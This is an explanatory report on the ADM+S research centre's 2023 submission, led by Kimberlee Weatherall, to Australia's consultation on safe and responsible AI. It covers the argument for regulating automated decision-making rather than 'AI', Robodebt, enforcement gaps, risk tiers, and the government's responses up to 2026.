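# Kimberlee Weatherall and the ADM+S submission on Safe and Responsible AI in Australia

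## The 2023 consultation, the submission and the government's reply

On 1 June 2023, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a discussion paper, "Safe and responsible AI in Australia", and invited public comment on how the country should govern artificial intelligence (AI). Australia had no AI-specific law at the time. General statutes on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination applied to AI, alongside voluntary ethics principles. On 4 August, the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), a publicly funded research centre, responded with *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (Weatherall, Bednarz and colleagues, 2023). Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, was the lead author. The Australian Government replied to the submissions in *Safe and Responsible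 AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024), published on 17 January.

### What the discussion paper asked

*Mind the Gap*, by the law firm Cornwalls, quotes the department as wanting "to identify potential gaps in the existing domestic governance landscape". The department also wanted to hear what might fill them. According to Cyber Daily's *Australian government releases discussion paper on the responsible use of AI* (2023), the first step was to establish how far existing frameworks already provided the safeguards people wanted.

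The department's consultation paper contained twenty questions, which are reproduced in RIMPA's *Supporting responsible AI*, an appeal to information managers for comments. They cover definitions, gaps in the law, foreign models, government use of AI, transparency and outright bans. Question 8 asked when generic solutions work best and when technology-specific ones do. The last seven concern a risk-based approach, in which regulatory duties increase with the risk posed by a system or its use. Sidley's *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023), another law firm's briefing, describes this as the approach the department favoured in the paper.

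The paper sketched three levels of risk. The table gives the paper's wording for each, along with the duties and examples listed in Sidley and Mallesons' *Have your say on the regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Australia*.

| Level | Impacts | Main duties | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor impacts that are "limited, reversible or brief" | Basic self-assessment, a general explanation, training for users | Spam filters, computer chess, chatbots that point customers to services |
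| Medium | High impacts that are "ongoing and difficult to reverse" | Fuller self-assessment, plain-language notices, meaningful points of human involvement | Preliminary credit checks on business loans, generative AI that assesses students and teachers, chatbots that direct people to emergency services |
| High | Very high impacts that are "systemic, irreversible or perpetual" | Impact assessment with peer review by outside experts, published explanations, external audits | Surgical robots, real-time decisions in self-driving cars |

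### Who wrote the submission

Weatherall works on technology law and intellectual property, including who holds rights in data. On 7 June 2023, six days after the discussion paper came out, Weatherall gave a talk on regulating generative AI at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute. The submission included a diagram from that talk, and an adapted version later appeared in the government's reply.

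ADM+S opened in mid-2020 with funding from the Australian Research Council. It has more than 80 researchers across nine universities, drawn from the humanities, the social sciences and technology, who study automated decision-making (ADM) in news and media, social services, health and transport. ADM covers any technology that assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers, whether or not it uses AI. Researchers who study ADM in welfare systems encounter a lot of old software, which partly explains the centre's position.

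Twenty-seven contributing authors supplied material, which Weatherall "led and consolidated", according to the centre's announcement, *ADM+S Submission on Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (Campbell, 2023). The submission states that contributors and members of the centre do not necessarily all agree with every comment. It does not record who disagreed with what, so its recommendations are best read as the centre's consolidated view rather than Weatherall's personal programme. The submission addresses 14 of the 20 questions. For the question about private bodies that check products against standards, it mostly refers the department to a separate submission by Henry Fraser and other ADM+S researchers.

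### The argument against regulating "AI"

The submission does not answer question 8, on technology-specific solutions, but its answer to question 1, on definitions, makes its position clear. Weatherall and colleagues object to using any definition of AI to set the scope of a law. They write that rules should target "categories of activities, behaviours, decisions or outcomes", and cite work by the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses on the problems with treating technology as a regulatory target.

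If parliament imposed risk assessments, notices and audits only on AI systems, firms would have a reason to choose older rules-based tools over machine-learning ones, even where the newer tools did the job better. A firm that had already built its tool would have a reason to argue that it was not AI. Weatherall and colleagues say that experience with the NSW AI Assurance Framework, a New South Wales government scheme for reviewing AI projects, points to this behaviour, though they describe no cases. Similar harms from simpler software would escape the new law or fall under a different one. The overlap between laws would also burden businesses, since a single product can have both "intelligent" and "non-intelligent" functions.

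The worries about avoidance apply to almost any legal threshold. A law about automated decisions would give firms a reason to claim that a person had made the decision. The submission's definition of ADM, which draws on a Canadian government directive, largely prevents this because it includes systems that only recommend a decision, guide an official through the facts or automate part of the fact-finding.

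The point about simpler software is better supported, because Australia had a recent example in Robodebt, a government scheme of the later 2010s that automated the raising of welfare debts. A Royal Commission condemned it in July 2023, weeks before the submission went in. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight while on benefits. In an invented example, someone earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, at $2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefits, correctly reporting no income. Spread over 26 fortnights, $26,000 comes to $1,000 a fortnight. The person therefore appears to have left $1,000 undeclared for every fortnight on benefits, and is charged a debt they do not owe.

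The scheme's calculations required only a division and a comparison, technology the submission describes as "basic and many decades old, and definitely not AI". A risk framework confined to AI would not have required anyone to assess the scheme, explain it or let outsiders audit it. The ADM definition clearly covers the scheme because it includes systems that automatically apply pre-defined rules. The discussion paper had defined both terms, so the open question was which one would determine what the framework covered.

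Robodebt is very strong evidence that a law limited to AI would miss serious automated harm. It does not show that a law with a wider scope would have stopped the scheme. Administrative law already bound the officials who ran it, and they ran it for years regardless, partly because enforcement was weak.

### The case for an AI-specific law

The ADM+S submission itself contains some of the best material for the opposing case. It notes that an AI system may give a different diagnosis or visa decision one time in a hundred, for no obvious reason, and contrasts this with Robodebt, whose rules were fixed. Repeated testing before release is a sensible duty for a system whose output varies, but it would reveal little about a system with fixed rules, where somebody needs to read the rules and ask whether they are lawful. If the two kinds of system fail differently, there is some reason to write different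 duties for them.

Foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, raise a harder problem. Their developers may not know how others will use them but, as Weatherall and colleagues observe, may be the only people able to fix a fault such as bias. A rule about lending applies to the bank that deploys the model, but does not clearly apply to the company that trained it. The Gradient Institute went further in its response to the discussion paper, arguing that the most capable of these models create new risks to public safety that the proposed approach neither acknowledged nor addressed.

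Training and releasing a general-purpose model is arguably an activity that a law can name, but the law would then have to define what is being released. The submission does offer a definition of "foundation model". It also concedes in a footnote that ADM does not cover everything generative AI can do to people. A faked video of a politician, for example, is not a decision about anyone. The submission's argument therefore works well for organisations that use AI systems but less well for those that build the largest models.

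Definitions of AI can also become outdated. The discussion paper's definition referred to "human-defined objectives", and Weatherall and colleagues doubted that this covered software agents that set some of their own sub-goals. Their example in 2023 was AutoGPT, an experimental program. Their doubt was fair, since agents of that kind are now ordinary commercial products.

### The other camps

In its interim response, the government divided opinion roughly into two groups. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws through amendments or guidance from regulators. Consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or a dedicated AI Act like those the European Union, Canada and Korea were pursuing. The government also reported broad agreement that voluntary promises from companies were not enough for systems capable of causing harm.

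Industry groups based their position on the many laws that firms already had to follow. Insurance is a regulated industry, and members of the insurance technology association Insurtech Australia were using AI for fraud detection, pricing and claims when it made its *Submission to Discussion Paper* (2023). The association supported practical guidance and education, which it expected to increase adoption and encourage lawful use. The business lobby was also concerned about Australia diverging from other countries, and the Australian Chamber's *Response to the ‘Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Australia’* stressed harmony with international frameworks so that the sector could keep growing.

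Advocacy groups were dissatisfied with the rules Australian industry had previously written for itself. Reset.Tech Australia's *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (2023) recounts how the online safety regulator rejected technology companies' first draft codes, then accepted six on the second attempt and permanently rejected two. The group also cites a December 2022 poll of 1,502 adults, in which only 21% trusted the social media industry to write its own codes. This evidence concerns social media rather than AI, but some of the same companies work in both. Floreani's *Submission* (2023) for Digital Rights Watch also opposed voluntary codes and called for a federal Human Rights Charter and a ban on real-time facial recognition.

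The Human Technology Institute (2023) at the University of Technology Sydney responded to industry's fear that new rules would slow innovation. It granted that badly drafted laws can do this, but added that inadequate or uncertain law encourages harmful innovation and discourages the responsible kind.

The two groups were less clear-cut than the government's summary suggests. Reset.Tech Australia and Digital Rights Watch both strongly emphasised reforming privacy law, which means amending an existing statute. The law firm HSF Kramer (2023) found that views diverged across the AI industry's submissions. ADM+S fits neither group well. Its researchers shared industry's doubts about a statute for AI, but they wanted rules that would cover more systems, including mundane ones. They also wanted existing laws revised and better enforced, along with ex ante rules, which require action before harm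 occurs.

### The interim response and the borrowed diagram

The Australian Government counted more than 500 submissions to the consultation, about a fifth of them from individuals. Another 345 people attended virtual town halls, and more than 200 came to roundtables.

The interim response mostly set out a direction. It committed the government to five principles: taking a risk-based approach, keeping burdens balanced and proportionate, being collaborative and transparent, acting as a trusted international partner, and putting the community first. As next steps, the government would try to prevent harm through testing, transparency and accountability; clarify and strengthen existing laws; work with other countries on safety; and maximise the benefits of AI. The immediate measures were modest: a voluntary safety standard, talks with industry on voluntary labelling of AI-generated material,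 and a temporary expert group. The government would also consider and consult on "mandatory guardrails", which were binding duties for high-risk settings.

The part of the document on harms includes a diagram of an AI system's lifecycle, which the government says draws on the ADM+S submission. The diagram starts with the collection and cleaning of data, where developers may infringe intellectual property or build in bias. Next is training, which has environmental costs and where designers may not guard against harmful uses. The model then reaches users through an app or an existing service, and a few dominant products may distort the market. Finally, the model produces outputs, which can discriminate against or deceive individuals and damage political cohesion, labour markets and human rights.

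Campbell (2024), in *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government's Interim Response*, reported the credit two days after publication. The credit is good evidence that officials read the submission and found part of it useful, but weak evidence of influence on policy, because the diagram maps where harms arise and recommends no law. Weatherall and colleagues had used the diagram to argue that organisations would need guidance on which risks to look for, which commits a government to very little. ADM+S also had an earlier route into the process, because two of the submission's contributors, Julian Thomas and Jean Burgess, had co-led a report on generative AI for the government's science council that informed the discussion paper. Agreement on policy does not prove much either. The interim response favours preventing harm before it occurs, but it attributes that idea to many submissions.

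The government left open whether to regulate AI as such. In *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, Ed Husic, the minister for industry and science, said that guardrails might come through changes to existing laws or through new laws specific to AI. The interim response notes that some submissions wanted "technology neutral" rules. It also says that the speed and scale of AI make harms worse, and sometimes irreversible, "such that an AI-specific response may be needed". Weatherall and colleagues had taken the same premise about speed and scale as a reason to act early, but they did not want the word "AI" to determine which systems the law would cover.

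## Gaps in the law, weak enforcement and the capacity of regulators

People harmed by an automated system can go without a remedy because the law does not treat the harm as a wrong, or because they have no practical way to bring a claim. Weatherall and her colleagues asked the government to examine both problems. Creating a new right solves the first but may not help people who lack the money or evidence to use it. Weatherall and her colleagues added that some victims wait years for a royal commission, as the victims of Robodebt did.

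### Where the law runs out

A table in the submission covers ten areas of law, five of which appear below. Its entries are mostly questions, and many concern generative AI. The authors offered them as preliminary comments.

| Area of law | Questions raised in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Harmful online content | Are takedowns after publication enough when anyone can generate material at scale? Can an automated system bully or defame someone if the rule depends on intent? |
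| Consumer protection | When does influencing a customer's emotions become unfair? How can people compare deals if prices and descriptions change every time they look? |
| Administrative law | Can an automated system make a "decision", and who is the decision-maker? |
| Professional regulation | When does a chatbot's personalised answer count as legal, medical or financial advice? |
| Political advertising | Should the law stop political actors from spreading misleading synthetic media? |

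Administrative law already had to deal with automated decisions. For more than 30 years, social security law had recognised that a computer could make decisions on behalf of the head of the department. But according to Weatherall and colleagues, a 2018 tax case, *Pintarich*, complicated the legal status of automated decisions.

Discrimination law has gaps in both coverage and enforcement. If an insurer uses a model to charge more in poor suburbs, customers there may have no claim, because anti-discrimination statutes protect listed groups and people on low incomes are not among them. Women do have a right not to suffer sex discrimination, but if software shows a job advertisement mostly to men, a woman who never sees it won't know to complain.

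Weatherall and colleagues asked whether organisations should have a positive duty to deploy only non-discriminatory systems. Organisations would then have to find any bias themselves. Parliament would have to word such a duty carefully, because a system that passes one common statistical test of fairness may fail another.

Negligence law is harder to apply to the company at the top of the supply chain. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and caused the damage by breaching it. Suppose a developer trains a foundation model, a second firm adapts it into a health app, and the app wrongly advises a user with chest pains to rest. Consumer guarantees, which are statutory promises about quality, seem likely to apply to the app provider. But the developer has no contract with the user, may not know that the app exists and does not control how the second firm presents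 the app's advice. Weatherall and colleagues expected that claimants would struggle to show foreseeability, proximity and control. They concluded that arguably neither negligence nor consumer law imposes a duty on the developer.

The point is only arguable, because courts have extended negligence before. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a British case that Australian courts follow, the judges held that a drinks manufacturer could owe a duty to a woman whose friend had bought her a ginger beer. But that bottle reached her as it had left the factory, whereas the app's users receive a model that another firm has altered. A developer that promotes its model for medical use would probably be easier to sue than one that does not. The submission raised the possibility of statutory duties along the supply chain or a wider definition of "manufacturer". Either could settle the question without anyone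 having to fund a test case.

### Copyright and privacy in training data

Weatherall and colleagues wrote that, under Australian copyright law, developers should generally get permission and pay a fee before copying protected works to train a model. Australia had no exception for training, and its exceptions for fair dealing and temporary copies were unlikely to cover it. The United States has a broader "fair use" exception, and the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Singapore have exceptions for text and data mining, though some of these cover only certain uses. Copyright is also territorial, so if a company copied an Australian novelist's book in California, the novelist would generally have to rely on American law.

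The submission stated that if the government wanted companies to develop AI in Australia, it would need to take account of international practice and adjust copyright law accordingly. It also stated that the government should consider whether copyright was the right model if it wanted to promote creators' interests.

Weatherall and colleagues called privacy law's protection against the gathering of data for training "highly individualised and very limited". No Australian law explicitly prohibited scraping, the automated copying of material from websites. Some states had offences for accessing computers without authority, but no court had considered how these applied to scraping. A ban would have hindered independent researchers, who scrape platforms to study them. Weatherall and colleagues thought this research might need more protection, since platforms were increasingly blocking scrapers.

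### Why existing rights are hard to use

The enforcement argument starts with Australia's lack of a federal human rights act. Only Victoria, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory have human rights statutes. Elsewhere, lawyers have to fit a breach of rights into another kind of claim. They have sometimes succeeded, as in the Robodebt class action, but this takes skilled and persistent lawyers, whom most complainants cannot afford.

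Federal law gives people rights against discrimination and, to some extent, over their personal data. A complainant must first go to the Australian Human Rights Commission or, for privacy, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). The OAIC generally requires the person to complain to the organisation concerned before it will act. It may also decline to investigate if it sees no reasonable likelihood of settling the complaint through conciliation. In 2023 the Privacy Act gave individuals no direct right to sue. According to Weatherall and colleagues, the Human Rights Commission could not open cases on its own initiative or litigate in the public interest. Enforcement therefore depended heavily on the two agencies' budgets and priorities.

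Both agencies mainly resolve individual complaints through mediation. This may suit a person who wants an error corrected quickly, but a settlement sets no precedent for the next victim of the same system and reveals little about how that system fails.

Harms spread thinly over many people are even harder to pursue. Suppose a retailer's pricing software overcharges 200,000 customers by $15 each. The retailer gains $3 million, but no customer has much reason to spend months recovering $15, and a regulator may reject a single complaint as too minor.

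Proving a fault is also difficult. Suppose an AI system gives a harmful answer once in every thousand attempts. A complainant who enters the same question another 50 times has only about a 5% chance of seeing the fault again. Weatherall and colleagues said this makes it very difficult to prove that the event occurred. The difficulty is greatest when an answer leaves no record. Someone with a refusal letter can easily prove the refusal, but still has to show what went wrong inside a system whose records the firm holds. Weatherall and colleagues argued that firms know how unlikely liability is, and so have less incentive to prevent small, occasional or widely dispersed harms.

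The argument is based on how the institutions work rather than on counts of failed complaints, so it does not show how many people go without a remedy. Its legal reasoning is still persuasive, because a process built to review one decision at a time is poorly suited to finding a fault that a system repeats across thousands of decisions.

### More routes to court

Weatherall and colleagues wanted regulators to keep handling complaints and also be able to open their own investigations, because a regulator can spot patterns that individual complainants cannot. They also wanted class actions, individual rights to sue, and wider standing (legal permission to bring a case) for competitors and advocacy organisations. In the pricing example, a consumer group could then challenge the software on behalf of all 200,000 customers.

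The right to sue is arguably the most important item on this list. Australia already had class actions, including the Robodebt case and the pending suits against the telecommunications company Optus over lost data. But a class action only combines individual claims, so each member still needs their own right to sue.

The proposal on the burden of proof appears in a footnote, as something the government could consider. Individuals could recover damages if a firm failed to assess or reduce a risk properly and they then suffered harm. Since a claimant could rarely prove that the failure caused the harm, the court would presume that it did unless the firm showed otherwise. This is reasonable where the firm holds the records. The submission added that in some cases the firm should perhaps not be allowed to rebut the presumption. This is much harder to defend, because a firm might have to pay for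 harm it could prove it had not caused.

Businesses might fear a flood of lawsuits, but Weatherall and colleagues replied that litigation will always be hard, expensive and probably rare. They argued that the possibility of being sued still changes the incentives of every firm in a market. If the retailer in the example faces no risk of being sued, careful testing saves it nothing in damages. A 10% chance of having to repay $3 million is an expected cost of $300,000, which would justify a fair amount of testing. The argument is weaker for claims without merit, which a firm may settle because defending them costs more. It also depends on cases being common enough for firms to take the threat seriously.

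### A central function inside government

Weatherall and colleagues wanted existing regulators to enforce the law better, rather than a single new AI regulator. They proposed a central function to help, with technical expertise, access to outside experts and the power to drive practical change. It would lead on questions that cut across sectors, such as data quality and accountability along supply chains. It would also set a long-term strategy, organise public discussion and education, and advise regulators on technical matters. They admitted that this was "a tall order".

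They advised against relying solely on an independent ombudsman-style officer or an advisory body. An ombudsman mostly reacts to complaints, and an advisory body can only recommend. Both can create an appearance of action, though the authors still expected them to help collect information and identify patterns. To change the public sector itself, they suggested a body attached to a powerful ministry, with a broad mandate to supervise ADM across government. This part of the proposal did not cover private firms.

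The Human Technology Institute (HTI) preferred an AI Commissioner who would give independent expert advice to government and regulators, alongside wider law reform. Independence is an advantage because government departments ran Robodebt, and a supervisor answerable to a minister may struggle to stop a scheme that ministers want. A commissioner could object publicly but might have no power to make a department stop.

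### The government's answer in 2024

In its interim response, the Australian Government accepted that existing laws "do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur" and that the response to harms after they occur needed more work. By its count, submissions had identified at least ten legislative frameworks that might need updating or clarifying. Reforms already under way included changes to privacy law, a review of the Online Safety Act and research on AI and copyright.

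The government proposed less on enforcement. It noted the complaint that Australia had no suitable regulator or legislative foundation for a risk-based framework, but did not propose a regulator. Its next steps did not include wider standing for advocacy groups or a shift in the burden of proof.

Submissions had also urged the government to create a permanent advisory body. The government set up a temporary one and said it might consider a permanent body later. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024) lists twelve members, including Weatherall; Nicolas Suzor, another ADM+S researcher; Ed Santow, co-founder of HTI; and Bill Simpson-Young, co-founder of the Gradient Institute. The group first met on 2 February 2024, with a term ending on 30 June. It was to advise on transparency, testing and accountability, including options for mandatory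 guardrails. The government published those options that September, as ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024) reports. Membership gave Weatherall a more direct way to influence policy than a public submission, but only as an adviser. The announced remit did not mention rights to sue or regulators' budgets.

On 17 May, during the group's term, Weatherall led a second ADM+S submission, to a Senate inquiry. In *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence*, Weatherall, Angus and colleagues (2024) described actual reform as "extremely slow" and pointed out that many overseas cases about AI harms had relied on consumer and privacy rights that Australian law lacked. This was a useful addition to the 2023 argument because it indicated that general laws elsewhere were already producing cases against AI companies.

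The authors also asked whether a court could look for fault in choices about documentation, risk management or marketing when nobody can trace a specific error in the supply chain. In the health app example, a claimant might point to a developer's decision to promote its model for medical use without adequate warnings. They also asked whether product liability should cover software updates that introduce defects. They repeated the case for class actions and for letting representative groups sue, and noted that other countries were making sure their regulators had the resources and expertise to act.

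### Privacy and copyright by late 2026

Parliament has made the most progress on privacy. Ford's *Australia publishes initial proposals for second wave of Privacy Act reforms* reports that amendments passed in late 2024 gave the OAIC new enforcement powers and created a statutory tort, which lets individuals sue over serious invasions of privacy. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, reports that further rules under the 2024 Act take effect on 10 December 2026.

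The tort partly meets the demand for individual rights to sue, but its limit to "serious" invasions probably excludes many of the small, widespread harms that concerned ADM+S. The academic Rob Nicholls says in *Australia is eyeing a world‑first ‘fair and reasonable’ test for data collection* that few people know the tort exists and that it is expensive to litigate.

The government released a draft of the second round of privacy reforms on 31 August 2026. *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (Attorney-General's Department, 2026) explains that companies would have to meet a "fair and reasonable" test when they handle personal information, and could no longer justify collecting more than they need. Individuals could ask large digital platforms to destroy their data. The test would apply whatever technology a company used, which is consistent with the submission's view that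 laws should target activities. It could also apply to personal data collected to train a model, even if the person had technically consented.

The proposals on enforcement are narrower. Gadens' *Tranche 2 privacy reforms* (2026), a law firm's briefing, counts seven measures to make the OAIC more efficient among roughly 40 proposals. The draft leaves out a direct right for individuals to sue under the Privacy Act, although the government had accepted one in principle. Squire Patton Boggs' *Privacy reset on a deadline* (2026), from another law firm, predicts that the government will go no further than the draft. The Bill is not yet law. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform* (2026), consultation closed on 18 September and the text is still under consideration.

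The government has taken a clear position on copyright but has not yet settled the legislation. In a July 2026 media release, *AI in Australia's interests*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised that no company should use Australian creative works to train AI "without the artist’s control". Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year* quotes him as adding that "anything less is theft". Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* reported in August 2026 that consultation was continuing on whether creators needed further legislation and what form it should take.

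If the submission described the law correctly in 2023, developers training models in Australia already needed permission, so the promise largely restates that rule. Creators would gain more from a practical way to enforce the rule against companies that train their models abroad.

### New bodies and their budgets

The same July release announced an Office of AI within the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Its location closely matches the submission's advice to attach a central body to a powerful ministry. The office's job is to speed up the introduction of national AI standards, including rules on the power and water that data centres use, whereas ADM+S wanted a body to supervise automated systems across government.

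Other plans more closely match the gaps listed in the submission. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, also from July 2026, include a digital duty of care, which would require AI companies to address potential harm before it occurs. The government also intends to develop a framework for ADM in federal agencies and to examine consumer law on retail surveillance pricing. The effect of these commitments on enforcement will depend on who can bring a case when a company or agency fails to comply.

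The Australian AI Safety Institute, announced in November 2025, supplies some of the technical help that ADM+S had requested. Part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, it tests new models, helps regulators respond to emerging harms, and works on international governance. Its in-house specialists work with CSIRO, the national science agency, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. The institute has no regulatory powers. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* reports that the industry minister, Tim Ayres, told a Senate committee that it would provide advice rather than operate as a regulator.

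The Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR* lists $29.8 million for the institute over four years from 2025–26, or about $7.5 million a year, and $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. According to Dudley-Nicholson's figures, Canada's equivalent has about $10 million a year and the British institute $120 million. In *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, Weatherall (2026) called the institute "a critical step" but questioned whether its budget was enough. Singapore, which has a much smaller population than Australia, spends around $11 million a year on its institute.

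In November 2026 the government went beyond advice and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. According to Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026), companies would have to report security incidents and allow independent evaluations of their models. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the duties would apply to developers of the most advanced models, and that the government had set no date for introducing the legislation. The regulator could give Australia a way to act against developers that negligence law may not reach. But a duty to report an incident to a regulator does not by itself entitle an injured user to damages, so the health app's user would still need their own legal claim.

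## Risk-based regulation and the fate of mandatory guardrails

Weatherall and her colleagues wanted duties that apply before an AI system causes harm, as well as a right to sue afterwards, because a system can harm many people before the first case reaches a court. They gave "qualified support" to the discussion paper's risk-based approach. A firm that has to look for risks during design can remove some of them before release, and it can be required to monitor for new ones afterwards. Their main reservation was that firms might ignore the duty or comply only superficially.

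### What makes a firm take the duty seriously

Weatherall and colleagues wrote that when a government tells firms to find and reduce risks, "there must be some kind of 'or what'". They wanted laws against the harmful act itself, backed by a credible threat of enforcement, as well as an enforced duty to assess risk. The European Union's draft AI Act added to data protection and other laws that already gave people remedies, so they argued that copying only the risk assessments would work less well in Australia than in Europe.

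A fine for neglecting the risk duty can make a firm assess its model, but it does not make the firm fix a harm that is otherwise lawful. Anti-discrimination law does not forbid the insurer's model from charging more in poor suburbs. If a regulator could fine the insurer $1 million for failing to assess the model, the insurer would carry out the assessment, record the higher premiums, decide that they were acceptable and keep charging them. But if an assessment showed that recruitment software was hiding job advertisements from women, the firm would have a strong reason to fix it, because its own records could help prove unlawful discrimination.

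The claim is too strong as a general rule. Australia already imposes safety duties on medical products before they reach the market, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) notes. A regulator can keep an unsafe device off the market without a patient having to sue. Penalties for breaching a duty can work if the duty sets a standard for the product and the regulator has the staff to check compliance. Weatherall and colleagues came close to this position when they asked whether Australia needed baseline standards in areas such as data quality and accuracy. But the discussion paper relied on self-assessment for low and medium risks, and their objection does apply to that. Penalties paid to the government also leave the injured person without compensation.

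### Who rates the risk

The EU's 2023 draft listed uses that counted as high-risk, such as certain uses in education, and imposed heavier duties on them. Weatherall and colleagues pointed out that ordinary risk management involves assessing how severe a harm would be, how likely it is and who would suffer it. Classifying systems from a list of uses leaves out most of that assessment. Software that assigns a student's grade is plainly high-risk, but other software involved in processing exam results may not be. Heavy duties on both could discourage small firms and cautious public agencies from adopting useful tools. The European Parliament had partly recognised this problem in its amendments, which made some requirements proportionate to a system's features and use.

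The discussion paper seemed to let organisations rate the risk of their own systems. Organisations often know their systems best, but they also save money by choosing a lower rating.

Weatherall and colleagues suggested a middle course in which regulations would name certain uses as higher-risk by default, but a firm could justify a lower rating in a written risk assessment, kept in case of an audit or dispute. An exam board, for example, could explain why its scheduling software did not need the same controls as its grading software. The law could also require a named person in the organisation to endorse the classification and the reasons for it. Public agencies might have to publish theirs in a register.

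This is better than either alternative because a firm has to give reasons that others can check later, though it still depends on somebody checking them. If the high-risk duties cost $200,000 and auditors examine one record in twenty, catching every false rating among those they examine, the penalty has to exceed $4 million to deter a firm that cares only about money from understating its risk. The default list also has to keep up with new uses, since a firm would not have to justify a low rating for an unlisted use.

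### A lost home and three levels of risk

The discussion paper's three risk levels produced odd results even when an assessor applied them honestly. Weatherall and colleagues gave the example of a person who loses a social security payment. Suppose an automated system wrongly stops the payment and the agency restores it six weeks later with arrears. The interruption is brief and reversible, which points to low risk, so the agency would owe only the lightest duties.

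But the person could not pay the rent during those six weeks and lost their home, which the back payment does not restore. If the assessor considers the effect on the person's life rather than just the payment, the harm is "ongoing and difficult to reverse", which makes it medium risk, and it may be irreversible, which would make it high risk.

Weatherall and colleagues also worried that a severe but brief harm would count as low-risk. On a strict reading, such a harm may not fit any level. It is too serious for the low level, which covers "minor" impacts, and too short for the medium level, which covers "ongoing" ones. If it is also reversible and affects only one person, it does not reach the high level either.

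They noted that Canada's directive on automated decisions used four levels, which might be a better model. They also disliked the message sent by calling a system medium-risk when the EU would call it high-risk. But an extra level would not solve the benefit problem, because the assessor would still need to be told to count the lasting effects of a temporary error.

Those effects also vary between people. ADM+S research classed 23.6% of Australians as digitally excluded or highly excluded, meaning they had trouble getting online, affording it or using digital services. Someone in a remote town without reliable internet may take weeks to restore a stopped payment that a claimant with a laptop might restore in days. Weatherall and colleagues therefore wanted risk assessments to consider digital exclusion and involve the people affected by a system.

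### Why Europe's rules might not transfer

The EU's approach relies on conformity assessment, in which a company shows that its product meets set standards, often with a certificate from an accredited private body. Weatherall and colleagues described the AI Act as effectively a product safety regime, built for a single market with a comprehensive network of standards. Australia had no comparable network of standards and certifiers, and its product safety law was not designed to harmonise trade between countries.

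They doubted that the method suited AI even in Europe. Most software has no established history of safety testing, and a technical standard may be a poor way to judge an effect on human rights. Later events lend this doubt some support. In *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) reported that Europe was struggling to implement its rules for high-risk uses. Both had contributed to the 2023 submission, so they were not neutral judges of it. Difficulty implementing the rules also does not prove that the method will fail.

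Australia could accept European certificates to save effort. That would help companies that sell in both markets, but a certificate might be weak evidence of how a system performs on Australians. Weatherall and colleagues warned, for example, that education software trained on American data might not suit Australian schools, whose students and circumstances differ.

### Foundation models

Risk management requires identifying what could go wrong, which the developer of a foundation model may be unable to do. Weatherall and colleagues noted that even experts could not predict everything the more powerful models would do. Some risks become visible only when another firm uses the model for a particular purpose, and a low-risk use may become high-risk after an upgrade. The amount of training data also makes its quality hard to police.

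In the earlier health app example, the developer knows how it trained the model and the app provider knows that patients are asking about chest pains, but neither knows enough to manage the risk alone. If several apps give the same bad advice, each provider may see only a few complaints and miss the common cause. Weatherall and colleagues wanted a mechanism to collect these complaints and pass the relevant information and responsibilities to whoever could act on them.

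EU lawmakers were still divided in 2023. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted to leave foundation models for a later law. The Parliament wanted developers to assess and reduce risks in the model itself and cooperate with firms that used it. The Parliament's version suited the coordination problem better, although Weatherall and colleagues noted that it was unclear how anyone would implement it.

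### Weighing benefits as well as harms

Weatherall and colleagues also offered an alternative to risk assessment, mainly for the public sector. They drew on legal scholar Margot Kaminski's argument that risk regulation tends to assume a technology will be used and to focus on reducing its harms, which can leave its claimed benefits unexamined.

Under a public-interest balancing test, like those in freedom of information law, an official would have to list the considerations for and against a system and record the weight given to each. An agency planning a chatbot might have to weigh the risk to privacy against the expected improvement in customer service. A risk assessment might lead the agency to encrypt the conversations. Under the balancing test, it would also have to consider whether service would improve, and whether the improvement justified collecting the conversations at all.

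The record would give a court or tribunal something to review, and Parliament could specify factors that officials must or must not consider. The weakness is that officials would have to judge how much weight each factor deserves. A department determined to save money could weight savings heavily and still produce a tidy record. The test would work best alongside firm legal limits, so that no expected savings could justify an unlawful scheme.

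### What the government promised in January 2024

In its interim response, the Australian Government adopted a risk-based framework and reported consensus among submissions that the approach was appropriate. It also listed limitations that closely matched those raised by ADM+S: categories could be reductive and miss risks that depend on context, frameworks might not predict the risks of general-purpose models, and firms assessing themselves would underestimate risk. The government said it needed to do more work to define "high-risk".

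The government's wording on mandatory safeguards was inconsistent. In one passage, it said it would focus on "what mandatory safety safeguards are appropriate", which implies that there would be some. In another, it said it would consider "whether mandatory safeguards are appropriate". The formal action was to "consider and consult on the case for and the form of" new guardrails, which left open whether to introduce them and what form they would take.

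### The September 2024 proposals

Eight months later the government came much closer to a law when the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a proposals paper, developed with the expert group that included Weatherall. The department reported that consultations had shown the current regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI.

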